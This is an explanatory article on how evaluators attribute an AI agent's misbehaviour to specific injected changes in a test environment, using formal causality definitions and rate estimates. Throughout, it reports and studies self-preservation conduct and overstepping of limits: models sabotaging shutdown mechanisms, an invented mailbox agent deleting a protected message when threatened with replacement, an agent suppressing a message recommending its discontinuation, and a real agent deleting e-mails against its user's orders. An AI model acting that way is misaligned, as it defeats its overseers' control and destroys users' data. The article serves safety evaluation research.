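# Attributing an AI agent's misbehavior to specific changes in its environment

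## The problem: several changes, one failure

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is an LLM that uses tools in a loop. It reads its instructions and whatever has happened so far, picks an action (such as opening a file or sending an e-mail), gets the result and repeats the process, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results is called a harness or scaffold. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the harness and model together as the thing under test.

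Evaluators test agents for dangerous behavior, mostly in simulated environments where the agent can't do real damage. They change the environment and watch what the agent does. Often they change several things at once and the agent misbehaves, but the result alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, including every action it took and every observation it received. Anthropic's guide calls this a "trial". *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls the step-by-step record a "trajectory", and "transcript" is also common. Two runs under identical conditions can differ because the model picks its words partly at random, so a test may pass once and fail the next time even if nothing has changed.

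An *injected change* is a deliberate change to something in the agent's environment, such as a message, tool result, file, instruction or permission. Some researchers call this an "environmental perturbation" or a "factor". Software engineers have long used a narrower version, fault injection, in which they break a component to see how the rest of the system responds.

The *outcome check* is the rule or judge that decides whether a run counts as misbehavior. It should check the state of the world before the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent says it has booked a flight, but the database may hold no reservation. When a simple rule isn't enough, evaluators use a second language model as the judge. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gave its judges a written description of the exact act to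 look for in each scenario and reworded it until the judges rarely disagreed with the human authors. The *misbehavior rate* is the share of repeated runs under the same conditions that the outcome check marks as misbehavior.

### Why evaluators change several things at once

Misbehavior is rare in an unaltered environment. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw none in the first versions of their test scenarios and had to modify the scenarios until some appeared. An evaluator who works this way tends to keep each change that seemed to help, so the environment that finally produces a failure may contain many of them.

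Varying several factors at once also takes fewer runs than testing them separately. The same study varied 12 factors across 11 environments and 23 models, choosing each factor's value at random and independently of the others, for a total of 628,653 samples. Every run therefore gives some information about all 12 factors, while testing them one at a time would need a separate batch of runs for each.

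Real workplaces also have several problems at once. *AgentGym2* (2026), a benchmark based on this observation, gives agents tasks with several real-world imperfections, then removes key ones from a subset of the tasks to measure their impact. Agents performed the tasks substantially better after the removals, but misbehavior may not follow the same pattern.

Some changes have an effect only when combined with others. Aditya and Gerson, two researchers in the MATS research programme, had the model Kimi K2.5 polish a funding e-mail for a company. In the files, the model discovers that the company's main client uses the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed the problem to investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically charged content lowered the rate to 35%, and only removing several factors together brought it near 3%. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden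 made no difference in the original version, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once other factors had been removed. An evaluator who changed one factor at a time would have missed this small effect.

### A mailbox with four changes

The following case is invented, numbers included. An agent looks after a mailbox and has an instruction to keep a certain message. It deletes the message. The evaluator had injected four changes:

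- A: an e-mail announcing that another system will replace the agent
- B: a goal for the agent, stated in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before any task)
- C: a broken archive tool
- D: a batch of irrelevant filler e-mails

A and B together trigger deletion with probability 0.6, and neither has any effect without the other. C triggers it with probability 0.4, whatever else is present. These two triggers are independent, and D does nothing. When all four changes are present, the message is not deleted only if both triggers fail, which has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the misbehavior rate is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76.

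| Changes present | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A alone, B alone or D alone | 0 |
| C alone | 0.40 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.40 |
| A and B | 0.60 |
| A, B and C | 0.76 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.76 |

Adding D to any row doesn't change its rate. An evaluator starts without this table. At first she has only something like 38 deletions in 50 runs with every change switched on, or perhaps only a single bad transcript.

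Three of the four changes closely resemble factors in the UK AISI study, which include a stated goal, a threat of replacement and filler content. In one of the study's scenarios, an assistant suppresses a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. Unlike D, though, real filler can affect behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues found that misbehavior rose with richer filler in Anthropic's models, fell in Meta's and hardly changed in Google's. Investigators therefore need to measure whether a change is inert for the agent they are studying.

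### Three questions that sound like one

"What caused the deletion?" can mean at least three things.

The question may be which change raises the rate of misbehavior in general, which is answered by comparing rates across many runs. In the mailbox example, C raises the rate from 0 to 0.40 when it is the only change, and from 0.60 to 0.76 when A and B are also present. For real models, UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the institute's study, reports that giving a model an explicit goal and implying that the humans around it want something different each changed the rate of misbehavior by a factor of roughly 1.5.

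The question may instead be which change made a particular run fail, and the table is not enough to answer that. Out of 100 runs with all four changes, we would expect 36 in which only the A-and-B route triggers a deletion, 16 in which only the broken tool does, 24 in which both do, and 24 in which the message is not deleted. So a deletion picked at random from the 76 may have had nothing to do with the broken tool, even though the broken tool does raise the deletion rate. In the 24 runs where both trigger a deletion, the right answer depends on how one defines a cause.

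People who suffer an actual incident usually want this second kind of answer. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, ran an agent called OpenClaw on her e-mail with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted on the developer Simon Willison's weblog. It started deleting anyway and ignored her orders to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that the same workflow had run in a test inbox for weeks without trouble. Yue blamed compaction, in which an agent condenses its history when it runs out of room. She said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction was lost. Someone else suspected leftover instructions telling the agent to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had deleted all of those she could find but might have missed one,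 and that she had not figured that part out yet. With only one run, there was no failure rate to help choose between the two candidate causes. The published accounts also disagree about the outcome. Fortune says the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete e-mails.

In the remaining sense, the question is at which step the run went wrong. Huo and colleagues describe runs of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50. The step where an error becomes visible is therefore unlikely to be its cause. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden command to issue a full refund. The agent finds the customer's order, decides to refund the money, makes the payment and ends with a courteous note. Shah argues that it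 would be a mistake to blame the payment step, because it only carried out a decision made in the step before.

Researchers look for the *decisive step* in a failed run, but not all define it the same way. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a common definition, the earliest step whose correction alone would reverse the outcome. Shah looks for the latest step at which letting the agent decide again still rescues the run. When a run could be rescued at several steps, the two definitions can identify steps that are far apart.

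Identifying the step where an agent went wrong also doesn't show which change caused the failure. Suppose the mailbox agent settled on deletion at step 9. It may have done so because of the replacement e-mail and the goal, because the archive tool had just returned its third error, or for both reasons.

### Why the answer matters for safety

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, considers a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may be pursuing an aim that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten the instructions, and the deletion looks the same in each case. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on telling such cases apart, states in its abstract that concerning behavior alone does not establish misalignment, meaning aims in the model that conflict with those of its developers and users.

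Each explanation calls for a different repair. If A and B caused the deletion, the agent destroys messages when it has a goal and faces replacement. The people who train the model should address that, or the agent should be kept away from such work. If the agent misread what "keep" covered, somebody should rewrite the instruction. If the archive tool kept failing and the agent deleted the messages instead, an engineer should fix the tool and might also ask why deletion needed no confirmation. Sometimes the test itself is at fault. Anthropic describes an audit of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench that found tasks asking for a script without naming a file path, even though the grading tests assumed a particular one, so an agent could follow the instructions correctly and still fail.

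A dispute over shutdown shows why attribution matters. Palisade Research had reported that some models, partway through a set of maths problems, sabotage the mechanism that is about to switch them off. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When warned that it must accept a shutdown, the model complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 episodes. The team then reworded the instruction so that shutdown clearly took precedence over the maths, and told the model to keep issuing the command that would trigger shutdown. Compliance rose to 100%, and stayed there when the team added that a newer model would replace this one. The team attributed the original resistance to ambiguous instructions.

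Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, also found that wording matters, over more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. But some of their models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. A reader replying under the Google DeepMind post also objected that a clear order may simply outweigh the model's reasons for staying on, without showing that it had none. That seems right about the rewording, because a change can stop a behavior without reversing whatever started it. The DeepMind team's other experiment is better evidence. When they moved the shutdown to after the maths was finished, compliance was again 100%, which points to the unfinished task as a cause in that environment. This does not rule out a weaker preference for survival, and the team did not say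 it did.

Identifying the responsible change therefore does not establish a motive. In one of the UK AISI scenarios, the user asks the assistant to send an urgent e-mail opposing a purchase, and failing to send it counts as misbehavior. Recent Claude models practically never failed unless the scenario set their goal against the user's. Despite this pattern, Järviniemi and colleagues thought a benign explanation quite possible, because the transcripts showed that the models often asked the user for clarification before going ahead.

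### Four ways of looking for the cause

Researchers were explaining agents' behavior by changing their environments before LLM agents existed. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) uses six toy grid worlds to show that researchers could answer typical questions about why an agent acts by manipulating its world, but not by only watching it. In one of these worlds, two agents both found a reward in about 99% of mazes when the floor type matched the reward's location. When the researchers moved the reward independently of the floor, one agent still found it, but the other's success rate dropped to about 50% because it had been following the floor.

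When an LLM agent misbehaves with several injected changes in its environment, four approaches to finding the cause are in use or feasible. Evaluators can run the agent many times under different combinations of the changes and compare the misbehavior rates. They can remove changes while the failure persists, until every remaining change is needed to produce it. They can also replay a recorded run from an earlier state with one thing altered and let the same agent continue. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, after a real security incident in July 2026. They edited a summary of what the model had seen, resumed the task with simulated tools and compared what the model did. Finally, evaluators can give the transcript to an LLM judge and ask it to name the cause. This is the quickest approach, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp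 object that nobody can distinguish a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript.

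## Deciding what "the cause" means

In each of the 24 mailbox runs where both triggers fired, the agent had a goal and faced replacement, and the archive tool was also broken. Either trigger was enough to make the agent delete the message. Three definitions of a cause give different but correct answers about these runs. If a cause is a single change whose removal would have prevented the deletion, there was none, because removing any one change leaves a working trigger. If a cause is any change that contributed, three of the four changes count (the goal, the replacement e-mail and the broken tool). If a cause is whatever the evaluator would have had to remove to save the message, it is the broken tool plus either the goal or the replacement e-mail.

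An evaluator has to choose a definition before running any tests, because the definition determines which tests to run. Checking whether any single change made the difference takes one batch of runs per change, with that change removed. Checking pairs takes one batch per pair, which means 6 batches for the mailbox and 66 for a study with 12 factors. Working out which trigger acted first requires a log of the order of events, which has to be recorded during the run. Choosing late also leaves room for bias, because someone who suspected the broken tool from the start, or who built it, can pick a reasonable definition that supports the conclusion they prefer.

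Most of the disagreement is about what caused the outcome of a single run. A factor that did so is called an *actual cause*, and Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that a good definition of the term has proved very hard to find.

### The but-for test

Under a test courts have long used, a factor is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it.

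The test works for most failures in the mailbox. In the 36 runs out of 100 where only the goal and the threat together trigger deletion, removing either the goal or the threat would have saved the message. In the 16 where only the broken tool triggers it, removing the broken tool would have saved the message. In the 24 where the goal-threat pair and the broken tool are each enough to trigger deletion, the test identifies no cause. This is *overdetermination*, in which two or more sufficient causes are present, so removing any one of them leaves the outcome in place.

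The same thing happens in elections. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives the example of a candidate who wins 11–0. No single vote changed the result, so by the but-for test no voter caused the victory. This reasoning can seriously mislead someone evaluating an agent. If they remove one change at a time and see the message deleted every time, they might decide that the environment had no effect and the agent deletes messages regardless. But the mailbox agent never deletes anything when all four changes are absent.

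### Structural causal models

To repair the test, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first described the situation with a *structural causal model*, a list of variables with equations that show how some depend on others. Their *Causes and Explanations* (2005) compares the equals sign to assignment in a computer program, because the right-hand side determines the left but not the other way round. Variables with their own equations are endogenous, and those whose values come from outside the model are exogenous. A *context* is a full set of values for the exogenous variables.

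In the mailbox, let A, B, C and D equal 1 when the evaluator has injected that change and 0 when she has not. Let U₁ equal 1 if the agent would react to the goal and the threat on this occasion, and U₂ equal 1 if it would react to the broken tool. Then, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

Deleted = (A ∧ B ∧ U₁) ∨ (C ∧ U₂)

U₁ and U₂ are exogenous. U₁ equals 1 with probability 0.6 and U₂ with probability 0.4, and all the randomness in the example comes from them. Once their values are fixed, the equation has only one solution. In a run where both triggers fire, the equation reduces to (A ∧ B) ∨ C. The filler e-mails, D, do not appear in the equation.

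We work out what would have happened without the broken tool by replacing C's equation with C = 0 and solving again. Halpern and Pearl write this as (M, u) ⊨ [C ← 0] φ, meaning that the outcome φ would hold in model M and context u if we set C to 0.

Only endogenous variables can be causes in their framework. If a model of a forest fire omits oxygen, oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire in that model. In the mailbox model the agent's own disposition to react is exogenous, so it cannot be a cause either. Such an analysis can compare the injected changes with each other but cannot determine whether the agent is also at fault.

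### The Halpern-Pearl conditions

Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for idea but allowed the test to take place under altered circumstances. The replacement e-mail makes no difference while the tool is broken, but it would if the tool worked. In their 2005 version, a set of variables X with actual values x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The suspected changes were present and the outcome happened.
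- **AC2:** The endogenous variables divide into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and there are alternative values x′ and w′ such that:
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ. If we alter the suspects and set W to w′, the outcome does not happen.
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W\* ← w′, Z\* ← z] φ for every subset W\* of W and Z\* of Z, where z stands for the actual values. If we put the suspects back, the outcome happens again, however many of the alterations to W we keep and however many variables in Z we hold at their actual values.
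- **AC3:** X is minimal. No smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 removes irrelevant details. Without it, the combination of dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of a fire. Part (b) ensures that the candidate causes, rather than the altered circumstances, bring about the outcome.

For the run in which both triggers fired, A is the suspect and W contains C, with an alternative value of 0. With the tool working, removing A prevents the deletion, so (a) holds. With A present, the agent deletes the message whether or not the tool works, so (b) holds and A is a cause. By the same reasoning, B and C are causes. D is not, because no change to the other variables makes the deletion depend on it.

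The 2001 version of the definition had a weaker part (b), and a counterexample to it by Hopkins and Pearl uses the mailbox formula. A prisoner will die if A loads a gun and B fires it, or if C alone loads and fires another. A loads, B does not fire, and C loads and fires. In mailbox terms, the agent faces replacement and a broken tool but has no goal. The 2001 version still counted A's loading as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. The 2005 version does not count it, because if C had not acted and B had still not fired, the prisoner would have survived even though A loaded the gun.

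Halpern thought the 2005 version still allowed too many imaginary circumstances. Suppose a candidate wins 17–2 while a third candidate gets no votes. Under the older versions the two people who voted against the winner are causes of the victory, because their votes would have mattered if eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate. His modified definition of 2015 keeps AC1 and AC3 and replaces AC2 with a single, stricter requirement:

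- **AC2(aᵐ):** There is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and an alternative x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If we alter the suspects while freezing some of the other variables at the values they really had, the outcome does not happen.

Part (b) is no longer necessary, because it follows automatically.

In the mailbox run, the tool really was broken, so we can no longer suppose that it worked. If we remove only A, C still triggers the deletion, even with the other changes frozen in place. Removing only B fails for the same reason, and removing only C fails because A and B remain. Removing A and C together saves the message, and neither is enough without the other, so {A, C} is a cause. So is {B, C}. {A, B} is not a cause, because C would still trigger the deletion, and {A, C, D} fails AC3 because D adds nothing. A, B and C are therefore each part of a cause, and D is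 not. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes.

### Enough to cause it, or enough to prevent it

Both versions look for changes whose removal would have prevented the outcome. The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test instead treats a factor as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which one version of this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition, and those conditions hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's examples.

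*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) uses sufficiency to find the cause of a security failure from a log. Its method first finds the shortest portion of the log that guarantees the violation, then removes actions that only allowed a program to continue and whose content made no difference. In the main example, a user checks a server's key with three notaries and trusts the majority. All three lie, and an attacker gets into the user's account. Any two lies would have been enough, so the method gives three separate causes, each containing a different pair of notaries. The user appears in all three despite having followed the protocol, and the paper explicitly distinguishes being a cause from being blameworthy.

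The mailbox has two minimal sufficient sets, {A, B} and {C}. These are also its *minimal failing sets*, which are sets of changes that produce the misbehavior but no longer do if any one change is removed. Breaking both sets requires removing one change from each, so the joint causes under the modified definition are {A, C} and {B, C}.

| Definition | Only A and B trigger deletion (36 runs) | Only C triggers it (16 runs) | Both do (24 runs) |
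|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test, one change at a time | A; B | C | None |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2005 | A; B | C | A; B; C |
| Halpern-Pearl, modified 2015 | A; B | C | {A, C}; {B, C} |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {A, B} | {C} | {A, B}; {C} |

The but-for test and the two versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition give different results only for the 24 runs with both triggers. This pattern extends beyond the mailbox, because Halpern proved that every but-for cause is also a cause under all versions of the definition.

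The difference between sufficient sets and removal sets matters in practice. An engineer who wants to reproduce the failure needs a sufficient set, such as {C}. If the engineer then repairs only the tool, the agent will still delete the message in 60% of runs. The approach of Datta and colleagues is also difficult to apply directly to LLM agents. It requires the violation to occur in every possible execution that contains the listed actions, but A and B together produce a deletion only 60% of the time. An evaluator would have to set a rate that counts as sufficient.

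### When one trigger gets there first

So far both triggers have acted at once. Now suppose the agent read the replacement e-mail, decided it was a threat to its goal and deleted the message before trying the archive tool. Most people would say the tool played no part in the deletion, even though the agent would otherwise have tried it a few steps later and deleted the message then. Philosophers call this *preemption*. In their standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later.

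The equation for the mailbox can't express this, because it has no variable for what happened along the way. We need two more. Let G be 1 if the agent deletes the message because of its goal, and T be 1 if it deletes the message because of the tool, which can only happen if the message is still there. In a run where the agent would react to either trigger:

- G = A ∧ B
- T = C ∧ ¬G
- Deleted = G ∨ T

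In the actual run, G was 1 and T was 0. The modified definition allows us to freeze T at 0, since the tool was not why the agent deleted the message. With T frozen, removing A makes G equal 0 and the message survives. A is therefore a but-for cause, given that the later events stay as they were, and so is B. C is not a cause, because removing it changes nothing and we can't freeze G at 0 when it was actually 1.

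Rerunning the task without A would wrongly make A seem irrelevant, because the agent would later find the tool broken and delete the message anyway. To apply the definition, the evaluator has to exclude the tool's effect from the comparison, for instance by counting only deletions that come before the first attempt to archive.

Halpern and Pass (2025) argue in *Causality Without Causal Models* that freezing variables is useful beyond the Suzy example because it isolates one route from cause to effect. In their example, gender influences a loan decision both through salary and through how reliable the applicant seems. Holding perceived reliability fixed shows how much gender affects the decision through salary alone.

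### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions all classify a factor as either a cause or not a cause. Chockler and Halpern used the 2001 definition to build a scale. A factor's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. If the factor isn't a cause, its responsibility is 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became critical, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each supporter's vote is already critical, so each supporter's responsibility is 1.

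When both mailbox triggers fire, A becomes critical only after one other change, fixing the tool, so its responsibility is 1/2. B and C also have responsibility 1/2. In a run where only the broken tool triggers the deletion, C has responsibility 1, and A and B have 0.

An evaluator often can't tell which kind of run she has. Chockler and Halpern handle uncertainty before an action by defining a *degree of blame*, which is the expected responsibility over the situations a person considered possible. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The evaluator can take a similar average after a failure. Over the 76 deletions, A and B each have an average responsibility of (36 × 1 + 24 × ½)/76 = 0.63, and C has (16 × 1 + 24 × ½)/76 = 0.37. These averages aren't meant to add up to 1. An evaluator who needs shares that add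 up to the total effect can use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors.

Some evidence suggests that the scale reflects how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group playing a counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted their judgments better than a simple counterfactual model did. The measure is less useful for comparing the strength of causes, because it counts changes and ignores how likely they are to work. In a run with both triggers, A and C get the same score even though the trigger involving A is more powerful.

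### The probability of necessity

Pearl's *probability of necessity* starts from rates, which an evaluator can measure. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), define it as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both did in fact occur:

PN = P(Y would be false if X were false | X is true and Y is true)

No one can observe the same run both with and without a change, so this needs assumptions. One is exogeneity, which means that nothing hidden influences both the presence of the factor and the outcome. Evaluators can secure this by assigning the changes themselves, ideally at random. The other is *monotonicity*: adding the change never prevents the outcome in any run. If both hold, then

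PN = (rate with the change − rate without it) / rate with the change

With everything else left in place, this is (0.76 − 0.40)/0.76 = 0.47 for A, the same for B, and (0.76 − 0.60)/0.76 = 0.21 for C. If an evaluator picks a deletion at random, there is a 47% chance that removing the replacement e-mail would have prevented it and a 21% chance that repairing the tool would have. In the remaining 0.24/0.76 = 32% of failures, none of these changes alone would have prevented the deletion. The values for A and B can't be added, because A and B are both necessary in the same 36 runs.

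Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a factor to at least double the risk before holding someone responsible, which corresponds to a probability of necessity above one half. The replacement e-mail multiplies the deletion rate by 1.9, so it would narrowly miss this standard, although it belongs to the stronger trigger.

They also define a probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding the factor would produce the outcome in a case that had neither. Under the same assumptions, it equals the rise in the failure rate divided by the share of runs without the factor that did not fail. This gives (0.76 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.60 for A and (0.76 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.40 for C. These figures equal the strengths of the two triggers, so an evaluator should use sufficiency to judge how dangerous a change is in a new setting. A's figure, however, applies only where B is also present.

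Monotonicity is the weakest assumption. A broken tool might prevent some deletions while causing others, perhaps because some agents give up before they read the replacement e-mail. UK AISI found that filler raised misbehavior in one company's models and lowered it in another's, so the direction of an effect is not obvious in advance. If monotonicity fails, the formula gives only a lower limit on the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl's bounds then allow values from 0.47 to 0.79 for A and from 0.21 to 0.53 for C. A change that lowers the overall rate must violate monotonicity, but one that raises the rate may still violate it in some runs.

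### Does the answer depend on how the model is written?

The choice of variables can change which trigger counts as a cause, even when investigators say nothing false about the run. In the mailbox run where both triggers acted at the same moment, one investigator might define G as "the goal and the threat triggered deletion" and T as "the tool alone triggered deletion". Then G is 1 and T is 0, the equations are identical to those for preemption, and the broken tool is not a cause. Another investigator might define one variable as "the tool triggered deletion" and the other as "the goal and the threat alone triggered deletion". With those variables, the tool is the only cause.

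Halpern discusses a forest fire with this structure, started by both lightning and an arsonist's match, and considers the result a strength. Someone who includes a variable for how the fire started presumably cares how it started. Halpern and Pearl had already called the dependence on a model "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it directs the argument to which model best represents the situation. That reply is fair when the parties agree on a model before they know whom it will favour, but much less reassuring when one investigator writes the model after reading the transcript.

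Halpern also accepted in 2008 that equations alone are not enough to identify the cause in every case. He proposed adding information about what is normal, so that far-fetched circumstances count for less. This approach suits injected changes, since removing one usually brings the environment closer to normal.

Halpern and Pass drop the requirement for structural equations. Their definition works in any framework that gives a meaning to counterfactuals of the form "if A were the case, then B would be the case", written A → B. A statement φ is a cause of ψ if both are true, if there is some other true statement τ such that (¬φ ∧ τ) → ¬ψ, and if φ is minimal. So φ is a but-for cause once we hold τ fixed. This is attractive for LLM agents because nobody can write down the equations of a large neural network, but an evaluator can often rerun the agent without a certain e-mail. The definition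 also covers causes that the older framework can't express, such as an agent's beliefs.

However, we must still choose which statements may serve as τ. If "either Suzy's rock or Billy's rock missed" is allowed, Billy counts as a cause of the broken bottle. If any "either/or" statement is allowed, every fact counts as a cause of every other fact.

In one of their examples, Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code, but he runs away. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, running away is a cause of the explosion because there is *some* code he could have entered instead. Under a strict form of the new definition, whether it is a cause depends on what he would actually have entered. An evaluator who removes a replacement e-mail must likewise decide what, if anything, to put in its place. She could leave a gap, put in a neutral message of the same length,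 or put in a message that forbids deletion. The last would probably prevent the deletion, but it would hardly show that the original e-mail caused it. She needs to specify the substitute in advance, along with the variables.

### Agents that respond to what happened before

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that the usual definitions can go wrong when agents act in sequence. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the water or the wine. An assassin watches and poisons the other drink, and the victim dies. Suppose the bodyguard chose the water. If we hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed and put the antidote in the wine instead, the victim lives, so under the modified definition the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death. But choosing the wine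 would not have saved the victim, because the assassin would then have poisoned the water.

The but-for test also has a problem when it allows sets of actions. For example, an assassin poisons the water early, and would have poisoned it later if it had not already been poisoned. Under the test, the joint cause is poisoning the water early and *not* poisoning it later, even though the second is only a consequence of the first.

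Their repair considers what each agent knew when it acted. They begin with a joint but-for cause and ask, for each action in it, whether the agent would have had the same information in the imagined world. If so, the action is part of the cause; otherwise, it becomes a background condition. Under this test, the bodyguard's action is not a cause, and in the early poisoning case, only the early act is.

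They tested the definitions on 250 simulated card games with two players on each side, looking for the actions that had kept one team from winning. In at least half of the games where that team took 12 actions, the modified definition wrongly treated two or more of them as parts of causes, and the but-for test wrongly treated three or more that way. Correcting such errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the measure.

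Changes that an evaluator fixes before a run begins mostly avoid this problem, because they don't respond to anything. A simulated colleague who sends a second, angrier e-mail only if the agent ignores the first is more like the assassin. The steps of the run are also exposed to the problem, since everything an agent does depends on what it has already seen.

### Can anyone compute it?

Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under his modified definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is harder for joint causes, and harder again under the 2005 version. This hardly matters with a handful of injected changes, because four changes have only 16 combinations and the work is in running the agent enough times on each. The difficulty becomes important when an investigator treats every step of a long run as a variable. Triantafyllou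 and colleagues searched exhaustively even for their card game, and limited the size of the causes they considered to keep the results readable.

The agent's randomness is a more serious obstacle. In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) applied the Halpern-Pearl definition to a learned controller for a simulated car that has to climb a hill. They looked for the responses that made the controller fail and for replacements that would make it succeed. They could check every candidate directly because they assumed a deterministic system and a simulator that could rerun it. In the mailbox example, we could say that "both triggers fired" only because we invented the example, whereas nobody observes U₁ and U₂ with a real agent.

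Triantafyllou and colleagues explain why collecting more data of the same kind can't solve this. Several structural models may fit all the observed probabilities and still give different answers about what would have happened in a given run. For example, the deletion rate is 0.76 both with and without the filler e-mails. The e-mails may do nothing in any run, as we have assumed, or they may cause deletions in some runs and prevent them in equally many others. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, the e-mails could have been necessary for as many as 32% of the deletions (this matches the share of overdetermined failures only by coincidence). Showing that a change has no effect on the rate therefore doesn't show that it was irrelevant to a particular failure.

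To get definite answers, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the randomness follows the Gumbel-Max model. Each possible action gets a score that combines its probability with a random draw, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. To imagine a different situation, we change the probabilities and keep the draws. The agent then switches to another action only if that action has become more likely relative to the one it took. For a single yes-or-no decision, this amounts to assuming monotonicity, so it is a reasonable convention, but the data can't confirm it.

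An evaluator who can restore the run to an earlier point can also let the agent continue from there many times, with and without the change, and report how often it deletes the message in each case. This does not show what the original run would have done, but it replaces an assumption about unseen randomness with rates that other people can measure.

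## Confirming the failure and making the run repeatable

Suppose the evaluator has one transcript in which the mailbox agent deletes the message it was told to keep. Before looking for the cause, she should confirm that the deletion really happened and that nothing was wrong with the environment apart from the four changes she injected. Then she needs to know how often the same conditions lead to a deletion. If she also wants to restore the run and change something before the agent continues, she needs evidence that a restored run behaves like the original.

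### Checking the test itself

Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, found that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. Jarmak distinguishes an outcome check that didn't run properly on the right material from one that ran properly but judged badly. The mailbox evaluator can test for both faults without running the agent. She deletes the protected message by hand in one copy of the mailbox, archives it in a second and leaves a third unchanged. The check should flag only the first copy. She should also confirm that the check examined the mailbox from this run and not an older one.

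Running the check can also cause data exported afterward to be wrong. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps, and reproduced 68 under their best settings. In 10 of these, the databases exported after the benchmark's checker had run had the wrong contents, because the checker had pointed the export code at a different copy of the data. Liu and Lu found no sign that the checker had damaged the original data or graded the runs wrongly. Saving a copy before the check runs avoids the problem.

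A fixture is the prepared data that a test starts from, and it becomes stale when something alters it after the evaluator sets it up. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, tried to reproduce 80 errors by replaying the recorded actions. The replay failed to reproduce the error in 15 cases, and a main reason was data left over from earlier tasks. In the mailbox, a leftover e-mail saying that old messages can be deleted would be an unintended fifth change.

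Tools need a similar check. The evaluator broke the archive tool on purpose, but the search tool may also have stopped working without her knowledge. She can call every tool from a short script and confirm that only the archive tool fails, and that it fails as she intended. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for office work, counts model failures separately from failures of the harness, sandbox, environment and grader. An evaluator who discards runs because of faults outside the model should apply the same rule to every run, whether or not the agent misbehaved, to avoid biasing the misbehavior rate.

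### Estimating the misbehavior rate

Next, the evaluator reruns the task under the same conditions, with all four changes in place. She should leave the original run out of the count, since she chose it because it failed.

Suppose the agent deletes the message in 8 of 10 new runs. The true rate could be well above or below 80%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For a share of runs, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which Shah also uses for replayed runs:

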